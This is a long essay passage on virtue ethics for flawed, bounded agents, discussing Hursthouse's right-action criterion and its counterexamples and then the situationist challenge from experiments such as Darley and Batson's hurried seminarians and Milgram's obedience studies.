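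Critics object that this replaces the archangel, who never miscalculates, with another idealized agent, the fully virtuous person, who never wants the wrong thing. Limited agents, such as a tired nurse who is tempted to go home early, are unlike both.

### The liar and the squash player

In "Virtue and Right" (2003), Robert Johnson described a habitual liar who wants to become honest and starts writing down every lie he tells, to give himself a reason to stop. It seems that he ought to do this, and we might even admire him for it. But an honest person would never do it, because she would have no lies to write down, so it isn't right by Hursthouse's criterion.

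Many sensible precautions raise the same problem. Johnson also mentions a shopper with a sweet tooth who stays out of the ice-cream aisle. Nieswandt and Hlobil (2018), in *Virtues for the Imperfect*, add Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows he can't resist the Sirens. A temperate person would need neither precaution.

Gary Watson's angry squash player has the opposite problem. He has just lost badly and is so furious that he will probably hit his opponent if he goes over to shake hands. A gracious loser would stay and shake hands, but the squash player should leave the court. So the claim that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would do it faces counterexamples in both directions, since there are right acts that no virtuous person would do, and acts a virtuous person would do that are wrong for someone else.

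A defender could say that the squash player needn't shake hands because his circumstances include his temper and so differ from a gracious loser's. But then no virtuous person could be in his circumstances, and the criterion can't be used to work out what he should do, just as it can't for the liar.

McAleer (2010) points out in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics* that feelings raise the problem too. Aristotle thought shame was good only in the sense that a person *would* feel it if he did something disgraceful. A virtuous person never does anything disgraceful, so she can't show the liar how ashamed to be.

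### Adviser, villain or target

One response is to deny that the liar's list is "right" in Hursthouse's sense. Daniel Russell (2008), in *That "Ought" Does Not Imply "Right"*, argues that people ought to do some things that aren't right actions. Hursthouse similarly withholds her "tick of approval" from some acts in tragic dilemmas. Nieswandt and Hlobil reply that the liar isn't in a tragic dilemma. He is doing something praiseworthy for good reasons, and a theory of ethics should be able to explain why.

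Hursthouse also offers rules such as "do what is honest" and "don't do what is cruel", which don't mention a perfect person but are difficult to apply. If the honest choice is whatever a practically wise person would choose in that situation, and she can't be in the liar's situation, we still don't know whether keeping the list is the honest choice.

The virtuous person might be more useful as an adviser than as an example. An honest friend could tell the liar to keep a list, though she doesn't need one herself, and a gracious loser could tell the squash player to go home. This advice is right in both cases. But the friend recommends the list because it will help the liar stop lying, and that seems to make keeping it right whether or not she recommends it. If so, her advice is evidence of what is right but doesn't define it. She may not be the best source of evidence either, since someone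 who has never been tempted to lie may know less about how to stop than a former liar.

Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, proposes defining right action by the virtuous person's reasons instead of by what she does. A virtuous person cares about keeping her character in good condition, so the liar may be acting for a reason she shares. McAleer doubts that the reasons are the same, since maintaining a good character is different from acquiring one. He also thinks reasons this broad allow too much. In the television series *Dexter*, a detective and her stepbrother, a serial killer who murders criminals, both want justice and a safer city. If a liar and an honest woman act for the same reason, it is hard to deny that the killer and the detective do too.

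McAleer suggests, as one of four solutions, that an act is wrong if a fully vicious person would characteristically do it. Such a person would never try to improve, so on this view it is wrong for a liar not to try. But Nieswandt and Hlobil point out that nobody could have every vice, because nobody can be both cowardly and rash about the same danger. If we instead use someone with only some vices, such as a swindler, then harmless things he characteristically does, like feeding his cat, would count as wrong.

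Swanton takes the virtuous person out of the definition of right action. On her account, each virtue has a target, and the target of determination, for example, is to keep trying hard. An act is virtuous in some respect if it hits the target of that virtue, and right if it is virtuous overall, by which she means that no better act was available. The person acting doesn't need to have the virtue. Aristotle noticed that someone who isn't literate can put a few words together correctly by accident, and in the same way a dishonest man can hit the target of self-improvement by keeping his list.

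Part of her case is that "any virtuous agent is necessarily limited". A kind and sensible woman may know nothing about medicine. Wise policymakers might restrict genetically modified food because nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous. If it turned out to be safe, they would have acted from virtue but missed one of benevolence's targets, making food cheaper and more plentiful.

Swanton concludes that virtuous people can't set the standard because they are bounded. But her own standard isn't bounded at all, because whether an act hits its target can depend on facts that nobody could have known. She accepts that this makes her view resemble consequentialism, and that her criterion isn't a method for making decisions. She also has no formula for weighing one virtue against another when an act is, say, both just and unkind, so the nurse would have to rely on her own judgement.

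### A virtuous person who could fail

Nieswandt and Hlobil try to keep the virtuous person as the standard. They argue that "what a virtuous person would do in these circumstances" is ambiguous. Let F mean that someone is fully virtuous, C that she is in the circumstances, and A that she does the act. The arrow □→ means "if this were so, that would be so", and the plain arrow means "if". The two readings are

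(F and C) □→ A

F → (C □→ A)

On the upper reading, we have to imagine someone who is both fully virtuous and a habitual liar, which is impossible. On the lower reading, we ask what someone who is fully virtuous now would do if she became a habitual liar, and perhaps she would write down her lies.

This requires a virtuous person to have dispositions that she never uses while she stays virtuous. Nieswandt and Hlobil compare these dispositions to the immune system. A healthy person is disposed to make antibodies if she catches a disease, but once she is making them she is no longer perfectly healthy. They also think that someone who could not fail would be useless as a model, just as a tightrope walker in a safety harness would be useless as a model for someone who has to cross without one.

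The comparison with the immune system is helpful but may support a different conclusion. Healthy people constantly fight off germs without falling ill. The moral equivalent would be someone who often catches and corrects her own small lapses, and she wouldn't be flawless. A woman who has become a habitual liar may also have lost the wish to be honest. Nieswandt and Hlobil have to assume that this wish would remain. They explain why it should by appealing to what people need in order to flourish, and they ultimately define right action in terms of flourishing too.

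### Learners and experts

Julia Annas treats virtue as something like a practical skill. A beginner at the piano copies her teacher and follows rules without quite seeing their point, whereas an expert understands what she is doing and can find her own way of playing. Likewise, a child may share her toys because her father tells her to, and an adult may share because she sees that someone has been left out. On this view, it would be odd to expect the same instructions for a habitual liar and an honest person to follow from a single criterion.

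Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, goes further, arguing that what morality requires of people depends on how virtuous they are. People who have risked their lives for strangers often believe they had to, while most of us think such acts are optional. Arridge thinks both are right, since the act was required of the hero but would have been optional for us. This view accepts what heroes say about their own duties, but it also implies that people acquire more duties as they become better, so someone who stays fairly selfish has fewer.

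Comparing virtue to a skill makes it important to know who the experts are. People who can't play the piano can still hear when somebody plays it badly, but it is less clear how a liar can tell who is an expert in honesty. Drawing on Annas, Liu (2026) argues in *A Developmental Approach to Virtue and Virtue Ethics* that learners can grasp what virtue is only by being transformed as they cultivate it, because part of being virtuous is an experience they can't get from studying theory. This is a reason to think the liar can't fully identify the experts. If Liu is right, philosophers who define virtue first and then ask how to acquire it also have the order wrong.

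This is plausible for some of what a virtuous person knows. Someone who has only ever told the truth out of fear probably doesn't know what it is like to find honesty easy. But a cult leader could also tell recruits that they will understand once they have joined. To tell a good teacher from a bad one, a learner needs some idea of virtue at the start. He may have one, since even a habitual liar usually knows he dislikes being lied to.

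Learners also face a more practical difficulty, because they may be unable to follow the usual advice to become virtuous by doing what virtuous people do. Good (2024), in *Moral Transformation in Theory, Practice, and Application*, considers a woman at a work party where two glasses of champagne are appropriate and someone offers her a third. At first, she takes it without a thought. Once she has decided to become temperate, she takes it while thinking that she shouldn't. Later she manages to refuse, and eventually she doesn't want it. Telling her to act like a temperate person is least helpful when she has just decided to change, because she can't yet do it. Good recommends exercises that work on her beliefs and desires first.

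Aristotle had advice for her too. In Book 2, chapter 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that because the mean is hard to hit, we should steer away from whichever extreme is more opposed to it. We should also find out which mistakes we are prone to, by noticing what we enjoy, and pull ourselves the other way, as people do when they straighten warped wood. Following this advice rather than copying the temperate, the woman at the party might do well to stop at one glass, while a colleague who is stiff and anxious about pleasure might do well to have the second.

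This is sound advice, but it depends on self-knowledge that the flaw itself may distort. An arrogant man who thinks he is too modest will pull in the wrong direction. A person can also pull too far. In *Against Idealization in Virtue Ethics*, Curzer (2015) describes Quigley, who worries that he takes more than his share without realizing it, and so always gives himself slightly less. His precaution is sensible, but the shares are still unfair. Aristotle is also explaining how to become good, not what makes an act right, so his advice can't replace Hursthouse's criterion. But it suggests that he never expected flawed people simply to imitate good ones.

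### The Stoic sage

The Stoics had a far more demanding ideal than Aristotle's. Like Socrates, they denied akrasia. They thought the adult mind has no separate part that could overpower reason, so a person does what she accepts as best at that moment. When she seems torn, on their view, her mind is switching between two judgements too quickly for her to notice. On this account, the nurse did think it better to leave, at least while she was walking to the door.

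The Stoics also held that ordinary passions are false judgements. In their view, to fear something is to judge that it is bad and approaching. Since they thought only vice is truly bad, they held that a patient who fears death is mistaken. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, explained why passions feel out of control by comparing them to running. A runner can't stop at will as a walker can, and anger likewise carries people further than they would choose.

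The Stoic model is the sage, who never makes these mistakes. Seneca thought that one might appear every five hundred years. Everyone else is a fool, and in the strictest version all fools are equally far from virtue, just as a man an arm's length below the surface drowns as surely as one at the bottom of the sea. The sage never believes anything false and never loses control of himself, but he isn't omniscient. He doesn't know what will happen tomorrow, and he withholds judgement when he can't be certain.

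The Stoics wrote much practical advice for people who are still making progress, so their ideal didn't stop them from helping ordinary people, but it did leave them with a rather thin description of such people. Aristotle can distinguish the continent nurse from the temperate one and rank both above the akratic one, whereas a strict Stoic has to call all three fools unless one of them is a sage.

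### Virtues for people with limits

Julia Driver, at the opposite extreme from the Stoics, thinks some virtues *require* ignorance. Her examples include modesty, which she thinks involves underestimating oneself, and blind charity, which means seeing the good in people and missing the bad. Neither the Stoic sage, who believes nothing false, nor Hare's archangel could have either virtue.

Driver counts a trait as a virtue if it tends to have good results, and she counts modesty because it prevents jealousy. Swanton thinks that modest people only need to avoid behavior like boasting and ranking themselves against others. They can do this while knowing exactly how good they are. The example of the great physicist who never thinks about his own talent seems to support Swanton's view. Even if Driver is right, her view is weak evidence about virtue ethics in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia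 of Philosophy entry on virtue ethics classes her theory as consequentialist because she explains virtue by its effects.

Adam Morton's *Bounded Thinking* (2012) comes closest to giving bounded agents virtues of their own. The book is about intellectual virtue and starts from the observation that people can easily describe problems they can't solve. Morton thinks they need virtues for managing this limitation, some of which sound like vices, such as ignoring evidence or not thinking too hard. He argues that no set of rules could replace these virtues, and that the best way for someone to tackle a problem depends on which virtues she has and lacks. A persistent researcher who is bad at recognizing dead ends might set herself a deadline, but a colleague who gives up too easily should not.

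Morton therefore starts from the conclusion of Johnson's objection. A thinker has to plan around her own weaknesses, much as the squash player has to plan around his temper. An agent with unlimited intelligence would have no use for the virtue of not thinking too hard. But Morton is mainly interested in whether people succeed in finding things out and getting things done, and someone can manage her limits very well while planning a fraud. The virtues he describes would need to be combined with others before they could guide the nurse.

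### Good enough, and only in places

Curzer asks why virtue ethicists need an ideal at all. Nobody has met a perfectly virtuous person, so it isn't obvious how we know what she is like, or why we should try to approximate her rather than just be "pretty darn good". He thinks we can tell that one person is more generous than another without an ideal, just as we can tell that one chair is better than another without any idea of the perfect chair. He concludes that anyone who uses an ideal needs to justify it.

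Some philosophers reply that "better" just means "closer to the ideal". The squash player is a problem for this view, since shaking hands would make him behave more like a gracious loser but would end badly. These philosophers could answer, correctly, that he would be better if his *temper* were closer to the ideal, but that doesn't help him decide what to do with the temper he has.

Curzer also lists harms that ideals can do. Perfectionists give up, and a man who bullies his wife can always point out how far she falls short of the ideal. These are real harms, but people can misuse more modest standards too.

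His alternative is a threshold. A trait is a virtue if the person who has it notices, feels, chooses and acts *well enough*, reliably but not always. This fits how people talk, because we call friends honest without thinking them perfect. But it undermines Hursthouse's criterion. Curzer imagines Larry, who is temperate except for one drinking binge he allows himself every ten years, on the Fourth of July. Looking forward to the binge keeps him sober the rest of the time, so it is part of his character, but it is still intemperate. If virtuous people are like Larry, some of what they characteristically do is wrong. If they are flawless, they can't be in the liar's position. Hursthouse can avoid either problem by changing what she means by "virtuous", but it is hard to see how she could avoid both.

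A threshold also raises a problem for the unity of the virtues, the ancient doctrine that anyone who has one virtue has them all. To see why the doctrine is plausible, suppose a kind nurse sees a senior doctor prescribe the wrong drug and is too timid to say so. Her patient suffers because she isn't brave, so perhaps she isn't reliably kind either. And to be brave she must know which risks are worth taking, which seems to require knowing how much everything else matters.

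Curzer replies that courage requires knowledge only about situations that involve danger. Someone could have all of that knowledge and still not know when to give up a pleasure for the sake of her reputation. In his numerical example, there are ten virtues, each covering 1,000 situations, and having a virtue means handling at least 995 of them well. Violet handles 996 well for each of the nine virtues other than courage. One of her four mistakes in each area also involves danger, a different situation each time. Those nine mistakes all count against her courage, so she handles at most 991 dangerous situations well and lacks courage despite having the other nine virtues.

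The example refutes the literal doctrine, but only narrowly, because Violet is very nearly brave. A defender could retreat to the weaker claim that nobody can be excellent in one area and terrible in the others. Curzer's case of a soldier who comes home from Iraq with post-traumatic stress is more persuasive. He now has fears he can't control, but he is as generous and funny as before, at least for a while. It would be strange to say that he stopped being generous on the day he stopped being brave. If someone can have one virtue without another, a learner doesn't need one perfect model. She can learn patience from one colleague and frankness from another, though she will have to decide for herself what to do when the two conflict.

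### Which limits remain

Whether virtue ethicists model bounded agents depends partly on whether we mean the people they describe or the person they hold up as a standard. Aristotle and his followers describe bounded people in more detail than most economists do, since they distinguish learners, the akratic and the continent. The Stoics describe them less well because they trace every failure to a false judgement.

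Nearly every version of the standard allows the virtuous person to be ignorant of some things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that a virtuous adult may fail through lack of knowledge, as long as she isn't to blame for the lack. Even the sage can't see the future. So the model person is usually bounded in something like Herbert Simon's sense, and in this respect she is much closer to the nurse than the archangel is.

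But the Stoics and the Aristotelians who require full virtue leave limits on self-control out of their models, and these are the limits that matter to the liar, the squash player and the woman with the champagne. Curzer's threshold allows for them, and Morton counts working around limits on thinking as a virtue. If the model person has limits, though, we can no longer define a right act as whatever that person would do. The liar can learn a lot from a friend who is honest on most days, but he can't assume that everything she does is right.

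## What experiments on situations show about character

Howard Curzer counts a trait as a virtue if it works well enough, reliably but not always. Since the late 1990s, some philosophers have argued that most people don't meet even a modest standard like his, because small differences between situations affect what people do more than differences in character. They took the name of this view, situationism, and most of their evidence from social psychology.

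*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) begins with someone leaving a telephone booth in a shopping plaza just as a woman drops a folder of papers. Doris thought that whether the caller stops to help might depend more on having just found a dime in the coin return than on being kind, though most of us would expect a kind caller to help.

### The argument against character

The situationist argument goes roughly as follows.

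1. Virtue ethicists hold that people can acquire broad, stable traits such as compassion, and that these traits explain what they do.
2. Someone with a trait like this would act on it across a wide range of situations, including unfavorable ones.
3. Experimenters find that people's conduct changes a great deal with small and morally irrelevant changes in the situation.
4. So few people, if any, have such traits.
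5. So virtue ethicists rely on a false picture of human psychology.

Doris rejects a view of character he calls globalism. According to the review of *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, globalists also think that good traits go together, so an honest person will tend to be compassionate. Doris accepts that people differ, but he thinks their traits are much narrower, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with friends. Someone with that trait may not be brave on land.

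Gilbert Harman went further and claimed, in a 1999 abstract reproduced on PhilArchive, that there is no evidence that people have character traits "in the relevant sense". He thought we see them everywhere because of the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining conduct by character and ignoring the situation. Clarke replies in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* that this error may be much less common in everyday life than in experiments. Even if the error is common, it doesn't prove Harman's claim, because people who exaggerate the influence of character could still be right that it has some.

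### The hurried seminarians

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) describes an experiment based on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass an injured man on the road and a Samaritan stops to help him. Darley and Batson asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and record a short talk. An assistant told some students that they were late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

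| Hurry | Students | Offered some help |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Intermediate | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| High | 10 | 1 (10%) |

About half the students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, and the others about careers for seminary graduates. In the first group 53% helped, compared with 29% in the second. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample is much too small to show that thinking about the parable has no effect, as people who retell the experiment often infer. By a standard approximation, the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points in the rate of helping to a rise of about 54.

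Nobody observed the same student twice, so the experiment doesn't directly show that anyone was inconsistent. But the late students were picked at random, so the groups should have contained similar people. Half of the 30 students who weren't late helped, but only one of the ten late students did. If those rates are right, at least four students in ten would help when they weren't late but not when they were. That is good evidence against widespread, reliable compassion, although the late group was so small that one more helper would have doubled its rate.

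Personality scores didn't predict who helped. However, the scores measured different ways of being religious, and no one measured how kind the students were. Hurry also explained only about 14% of the variation in helping (the correlation was −0.37). Three of the eight students with time to spare walked past the man, and hurry can't explain why they did and the other five didn't.

Students also helped in different ways. Some asked if the man was all right and accepted his answer that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest. Others wouldn't leave and tried to take him for coffee or tell him about Christ, while he grew worried that the next student would arrive. These persistent helpers tended to hold more orthodox religious beliefs. The finding is tentative because only 16 students helped, but it suggests that counting only who stopped misses much of what virtue ethicists mean by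 practical wisdom.

Darley and Batson offer two explanations for why the late students walked on. Some said afterwards that the man might have needed help, but apparently hadn't realized this as they passed him. Many virtue ethicists would count failing to notice something important as a moral failure in itself. Others arrived looking anxious, as if they had decided not to stop. They were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, so Darley and Batson suggest that "conflict, rather than callousness" explains what they did. Batson and other colleagues tested this idea in 1978 and found that hurry reduced helping mainly when students believed the experimenter badly needed their data.

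### The obedience experiments

Harman relied mainly on Stanley Milgram's work, as *Indispensability of Character* (2001) points out. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 40 men believed they were helping with a study of memory. Each had to give a man in the next room an electric shock whenever he answered wrongly, starting at 15 volts and adding 15 each time. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Twenty-six of the 40 went all the way to 450 volts.

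These men weren't indifferent. The paper *Situationism, going mental, and modal akrasia* (2014) quotes an observer's account of a confident businessman who was twitching and stuttering within 20 minutes. He muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" but obeyed to the end.

Ethical rules now prevent psychologists from repeating Milgram's whole procedure. Jerry Burger ran a shorter version in 2009, stopping everyone at 150 volts, when the man first demands to be let out. 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in the version of Milgram's experiment he was copying. Milgram's result is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of the early 1960s.

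### Coins, cookies and warm hands

Doris's telephone booth example comes from a 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin. They left a dime in the coin return for some callers but not others, then had a woman drop her papers nearby. According to *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975), 88% of those who found a dime helped her, compared with 4% of those who didn't.

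If a dime has this effect, premise 3 is secure. But according to the 2014 paper's notes, other researchers failed to replicate the result. Levin and Isen also reported in 1975 that people who found a dime were more likely to post a lost letter left by the telephone. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* lists one attempt to replicate that study, by Weyant and Clark, which also failed.

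Good moods may still make people more helpful. Merion West describes a field study that Robert Baron published in 1997, in which a stranger asked shoppers in a mall for change. Among shoppers who had just passed clothing stores, 22% of men and 17% of women helped, compared with 45% of men and 61% of women among those who had just passed places selling cookies or cinnamon rolls. LibreTexts' *The Role of Affect* cites a 1988 review for the claim that mood substantially influences helping. But researchers often leave failed studies unpublished, so reviews can miss them. The evidence for ego depletion also once looked good. In *Guilt, Shame, Sympathy, and Prosocial Behavior*, Dempsey and Mann (2017) tried to produce negative feelings in 202 students, for instance by making them think they had broken a researcher's computer, and found no differences between the conditions.

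Later studies have failed to confirm several other famous findings that trivial cues control behavior. Lawrence Williams and John Bargh reported that people who handled a hot pack were more likely than those who handled a cold one to choose a treat for a friend over one for themselves. *Replication of "Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth"* reports no such effect in three further tests with 861 participants in total. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reviews the claim that students walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. The original studies had 30 participants each and found effects of about one standard deviation. A study two years later found an effect about a quarter as large, which was not statistically significant.

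Milgram's result is the strongest that situationists rely on. The dime experiment is poor evidence. The effect of hurry is plausible but less certain than Milgram's result, and recent support for it is indirect. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* (2025) found that people set aside more time for a friend or colleague if they didn't think of helping as time lost to themselves.

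This matters for premise 3 because the better-supported results don't involve trivial differences. A man in a laboratory coat who insists that you continue puts pressure on you, and a person waiting for you has some claim on your time. Neither excuses shocking a stranger or walking past a sick man, but it is much less surprising that people give in to them than that their kindness should depend on a dime.

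### If virtue is rare

Even if premise 3 were entirely true, virtue ethicists could accept that few people have the virtues. The philosopher Christian Miller says in Wake Forest Magazine's *Q & A with Christian Miller* that the experiments suggest only that many people aren't compassionate, which is "not a bold claim" given human history. On this view, Harman is wrong to deny that any such traits exist, and we should expect about one reliable helper among ten hurried students.

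To answer this, a situationist would have to show that people *can't* acquire the virtues. *Situationism, going mental, and modal akrasia* points out that evidence can support such claims, since we know that no human can run 100 meters in three seconds. But we couldn't learn from watching forty ordinary runners how fast the best could become with training, and the experiments on helping didn't select or train anyone.

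If hardly anyone is honest or kind in the full sense, as this reply holds, we can't explain most people's good behavior by their virtues. Miller proposes that most people instead have "mixed traits", which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Character* describes as too good for vice and not good enough for virtue. Someone with a mixed trait helps in some circumstances, often partly because she feels guilty about something or is in a good mood. If so, most of our everyday judgements of character would be false. Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* disputes this, arguing that our judgements do converge on real psychological features of people.

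Rachana Kamtekar uses inconsistent behavior to support virtue ethics. In *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), she says that a person's character is the whole set of her desires, beliefs, goals and values, not a collection of separate dispositions to be helpful, punctual and so on. These desires, beliefs, goals and values may support each other or conflict. Making them support each other is an achievement of practical reason, and traditional virtue ethicists explain inconsistent behavior by the obstacles to it. A student who wants to help the man in the doorway, but also doesn't want to let the experimenter down, will look inconsistent to someone testing only for compassion.

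This fits Aristotle's account of akratic and continent people. But Kamtekar's reply can't show that anyone ever resolves the conflicts, and the experiments give no example of someone who clearly has.

### What counts as the same situation?

Premise 2 assumes that we know when two situations call for the same behavior. Suppose a boy hits other children when they tease him but never when they beat him at games. A psychologist who records only how often he is aggressive after something unpleasant will call him inconsistent. But if he sees teasing as an insult and losing as bad luck, he is quite predictable.

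Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda developed this idea into a theory they called the cognitive-affective personality system. The theory describes personality as a network of beliefs, feelings, goals and ways of interpreting events, which produces stable patterns of the form "if the situation seems like this, she does that". Mischel and Shoda found much more consistency in children's behavior when they grouped situations by what the situations meant to the child. Nancy Snow and Daniel Russell use the theory to defend virtue ethics, and Vigani also draws on it in her account of how virtuous people see situations. On this view, a compassionate person would be someone who reliably acts on what she sees as a need for help.

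The theory makes traits much more believable, but the 2014 paper raises a serious problem for it. Some of the hurried students apparently didn't see the man in the doorway as needing help. If we excuse them for this, we can excuse any failure of compassion by saying that the person saw the situation differently. The more feelings and values we include in the person's view, the closer we come to saying that they act compassionately whenever their compassion is active. Economists face the same danger when they redescribe outcomes to fit whatever someone chose.

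Snow could avoid this by treating how a person sees things as part of that person's character. Then a student whose lateness makes him miss the man's distress isn't fully compassionate, however consistently he acts on what he notices. But Snow would also be accepting much of what the situationists claim, since some students' ability to notice distress seems to have depended on their schedules.

### Averages and single occasions

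Another way to find consistency is to observe people more often. In a large study of children from 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May found that honesty in one situation had a correlation of only about 0.2 with honesty in another. That is very low, but a single test is a poor measure of anyone. If any two tests have a correlation of *r*, the average of *k* tests has a correlation with the average of *k* others of

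R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *r* at 0.2, we get these figures.

| Tests of each child | Correlation with the average of as many new tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

William Fleeson found a similar pattern in adults' daily lives. In a 2001 study, he had people report several times a day how they were behaving. The same person might be talkative at noon and silent by four, but each person's average behavior was very stable. So Harman's claim that there is no evidence of traits looks too strong.

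This is a better defence of traits than of virtues. The last column never rises above 0.45, however many tests we add, so even a child's long record is a poor guide to whether she will cheat this afternoon. A stable average can also be mediocre. A nurse who checks on her patients on 70% of nights, year after year, is very consistent, but patients can still come to harm on the nights she misses.

### Not seeing that one can stop

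*Situationism, going mental, and modal akrasia* tries to locate the inconsistency more exactly by distinguishing three stages: taking in the situation, deliberating about what to do, and carrying out the decision. On this account, character belongs mainly to deliberation. If emotion or hurry stops information from reaching that stage, the act is weak evidence about the person's character. Some of the late students may have been disposed to help anyone they judged to be in distress, but not have made that judgement in time. Aristotle described something similar in impetuous people, who act from passion before they have deliberated.

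Many of Milgram's participants don't fit this description, since they plainly knew that the man was suffering and seem to have thought they should stop. The paper suggests that their distress kept them from seeing that they *could* stop. It calls this modal akrasia because it is a failure to recognize what is possible. One participant kept repeating "It's got to go on", as if nobody in the room could stop it. Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett speculated that most participants would have pressed a big red stop button if one had been in front of them. The button would have made stopping look possible without giving them a new reason to stop.

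This is an unusual kind of akrasia, because Davidson defines an akratic person as believing that a better act is open to her, and these men supposedly didn't believe that. The paper accepts this and lets others call the state something else. Showing that the men were in this state at all is harder. Hilary Bok thinks they were torn between duties and never decided anything. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people obeyed because they identified with the experimenter's scientific aims, in which case many of them would have thought they were doing right. The men's distress is compatible with all three explanations.

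The defence is also modest, since it aims only to show that the experiments don't disprove the existence of virtues and gives no evidence that people have them. It works best for philosophers who separate character from perception. The paper acknowledges that those who don't, such as McDowell, are more exposed to the situationist argument. On their view, a kind person who fails to notice suffering whenever she is late has a defect in her kindness.

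They could take some comfort from evidence that people can learn to notice more. In a 1978 experiment by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, which the paper cites, people who had seen a short film or heard a lecture about how groups inhibit helping were more likely to help in a later staged emergency.

### Help from other people

Maria Merritt drew a different lesson in 2000, arguing that we can separate two things Aristotle asks of virtuous people. Their dispositions must be stable, and the stability must come from within them, so that they would stay virtuous in almost any company. Merritt thinks the experiments are evidence only against the second. People may be reliably kind or honest for decades if their friends, colleagues and institutions keep supporting them, and she finds room for this kind of virtue in Hume.

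Mark Alfano holds that virtue requires social reinforcement. He thinks calling people generous can make them more generous, so we may have reason to credit them with virtues they don't yet have.

Merritt's proposal describes most decent people well, but dependence on social support can also sustain bad conduct. Milgram's experimenter provided steady social support for giving shocks, and a nurse on a careless ward may become careless herself. Someone who relies on her surroundings needs at least enough virtue of her own to tell good surroundings from bad, and to leave or object when they get worse.

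Axtell (2017), in *Thinking Twice about Virtue and Vice*, asks a related question about knowledge. Alfano had argued that people reach most of their conclusions by quick rules of thumb. If these aren't intellectual virtues, and knowledge requires such virtues, then people know very little. If they are, someone has to explain how they can be reliable. Axtell replies that we don't have to judge their reliability in general, because a rule of thumb can work well in the environments it suits and badly elsewhere. He also thinks philosophers should consider the time, information and computing power people have when setting standards for reasoning. He thinks psychologists' findings are relevant to what those standards should be, but can't determine them.

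We can extend this to the seminarians. Keeping your mind on where you are going is a sensible habit when you are late, and in most alleys it does no harm. But the comparison with knowledge is limited. Axtell can say that someone knows the time even if a stopped clock in another room would have misled her. We expect more from virtues, particularly courage, because we need them most in unfavorable circumstances.

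### Would preferences predict any better?

The experiments raise a problem for other theories too. Badhwar (2014), in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, points out that almost every moral theory requires people to act for the right reasons. If people mostly act for the wrong reasons without knowing it, Kantians and many consequentialists also face this problem. Aikin, in *Moral Psychology*, notes that most moral theories also depend on assumptions about how people manage their preferences. A stable concern for strangers is as broad a disposition as compassion, even when expressed as a utility function.

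The belief-preference model explains some of the results. Suppose that helping the man in the doorway is worth 3 to a student, and that what he gives up by stopping is worth 1 if he has time and 5 if he is late. He will stop only if he has time. This explanation can be tested, because it predicts that a late student will also stop if someone tells him that the recording has been cancelled. But it doesn't fit the students who never considered stopping, unless the theorist adds an account of what they noticed.

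The model is worse at predicting Milgram's results. He paid participants $4.50 for coming and told them the money was theirs whatever happened. On the model, a man who didn't want to hurt anyone would have stopped, since he had nothing to gain by continuing. A theorist can attribute to him a strong preference for obeying, but she would have had no reason to do so before seeing the results. Ordinary judges of character did no better, since a group of Yale students who heard the experiment described beforehand expected only about 1% of people to continue to the end.

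Some virtue ethicists have talked as if most people were reliably compassionate, and the evidence counts against that. It doesn't count against Aristotle's description of people who fail to notice what matters, or who know what they should do and don't do it. That description didn't predict Milgram's figures either, but it separates failures that need different remedies. A nurse who forgets her last patient when she is rushed may need a list by the door. A nurse who thinks a doctor's order is dangerous, but feels she has no choice, needs someone to tell her that she can refuse.
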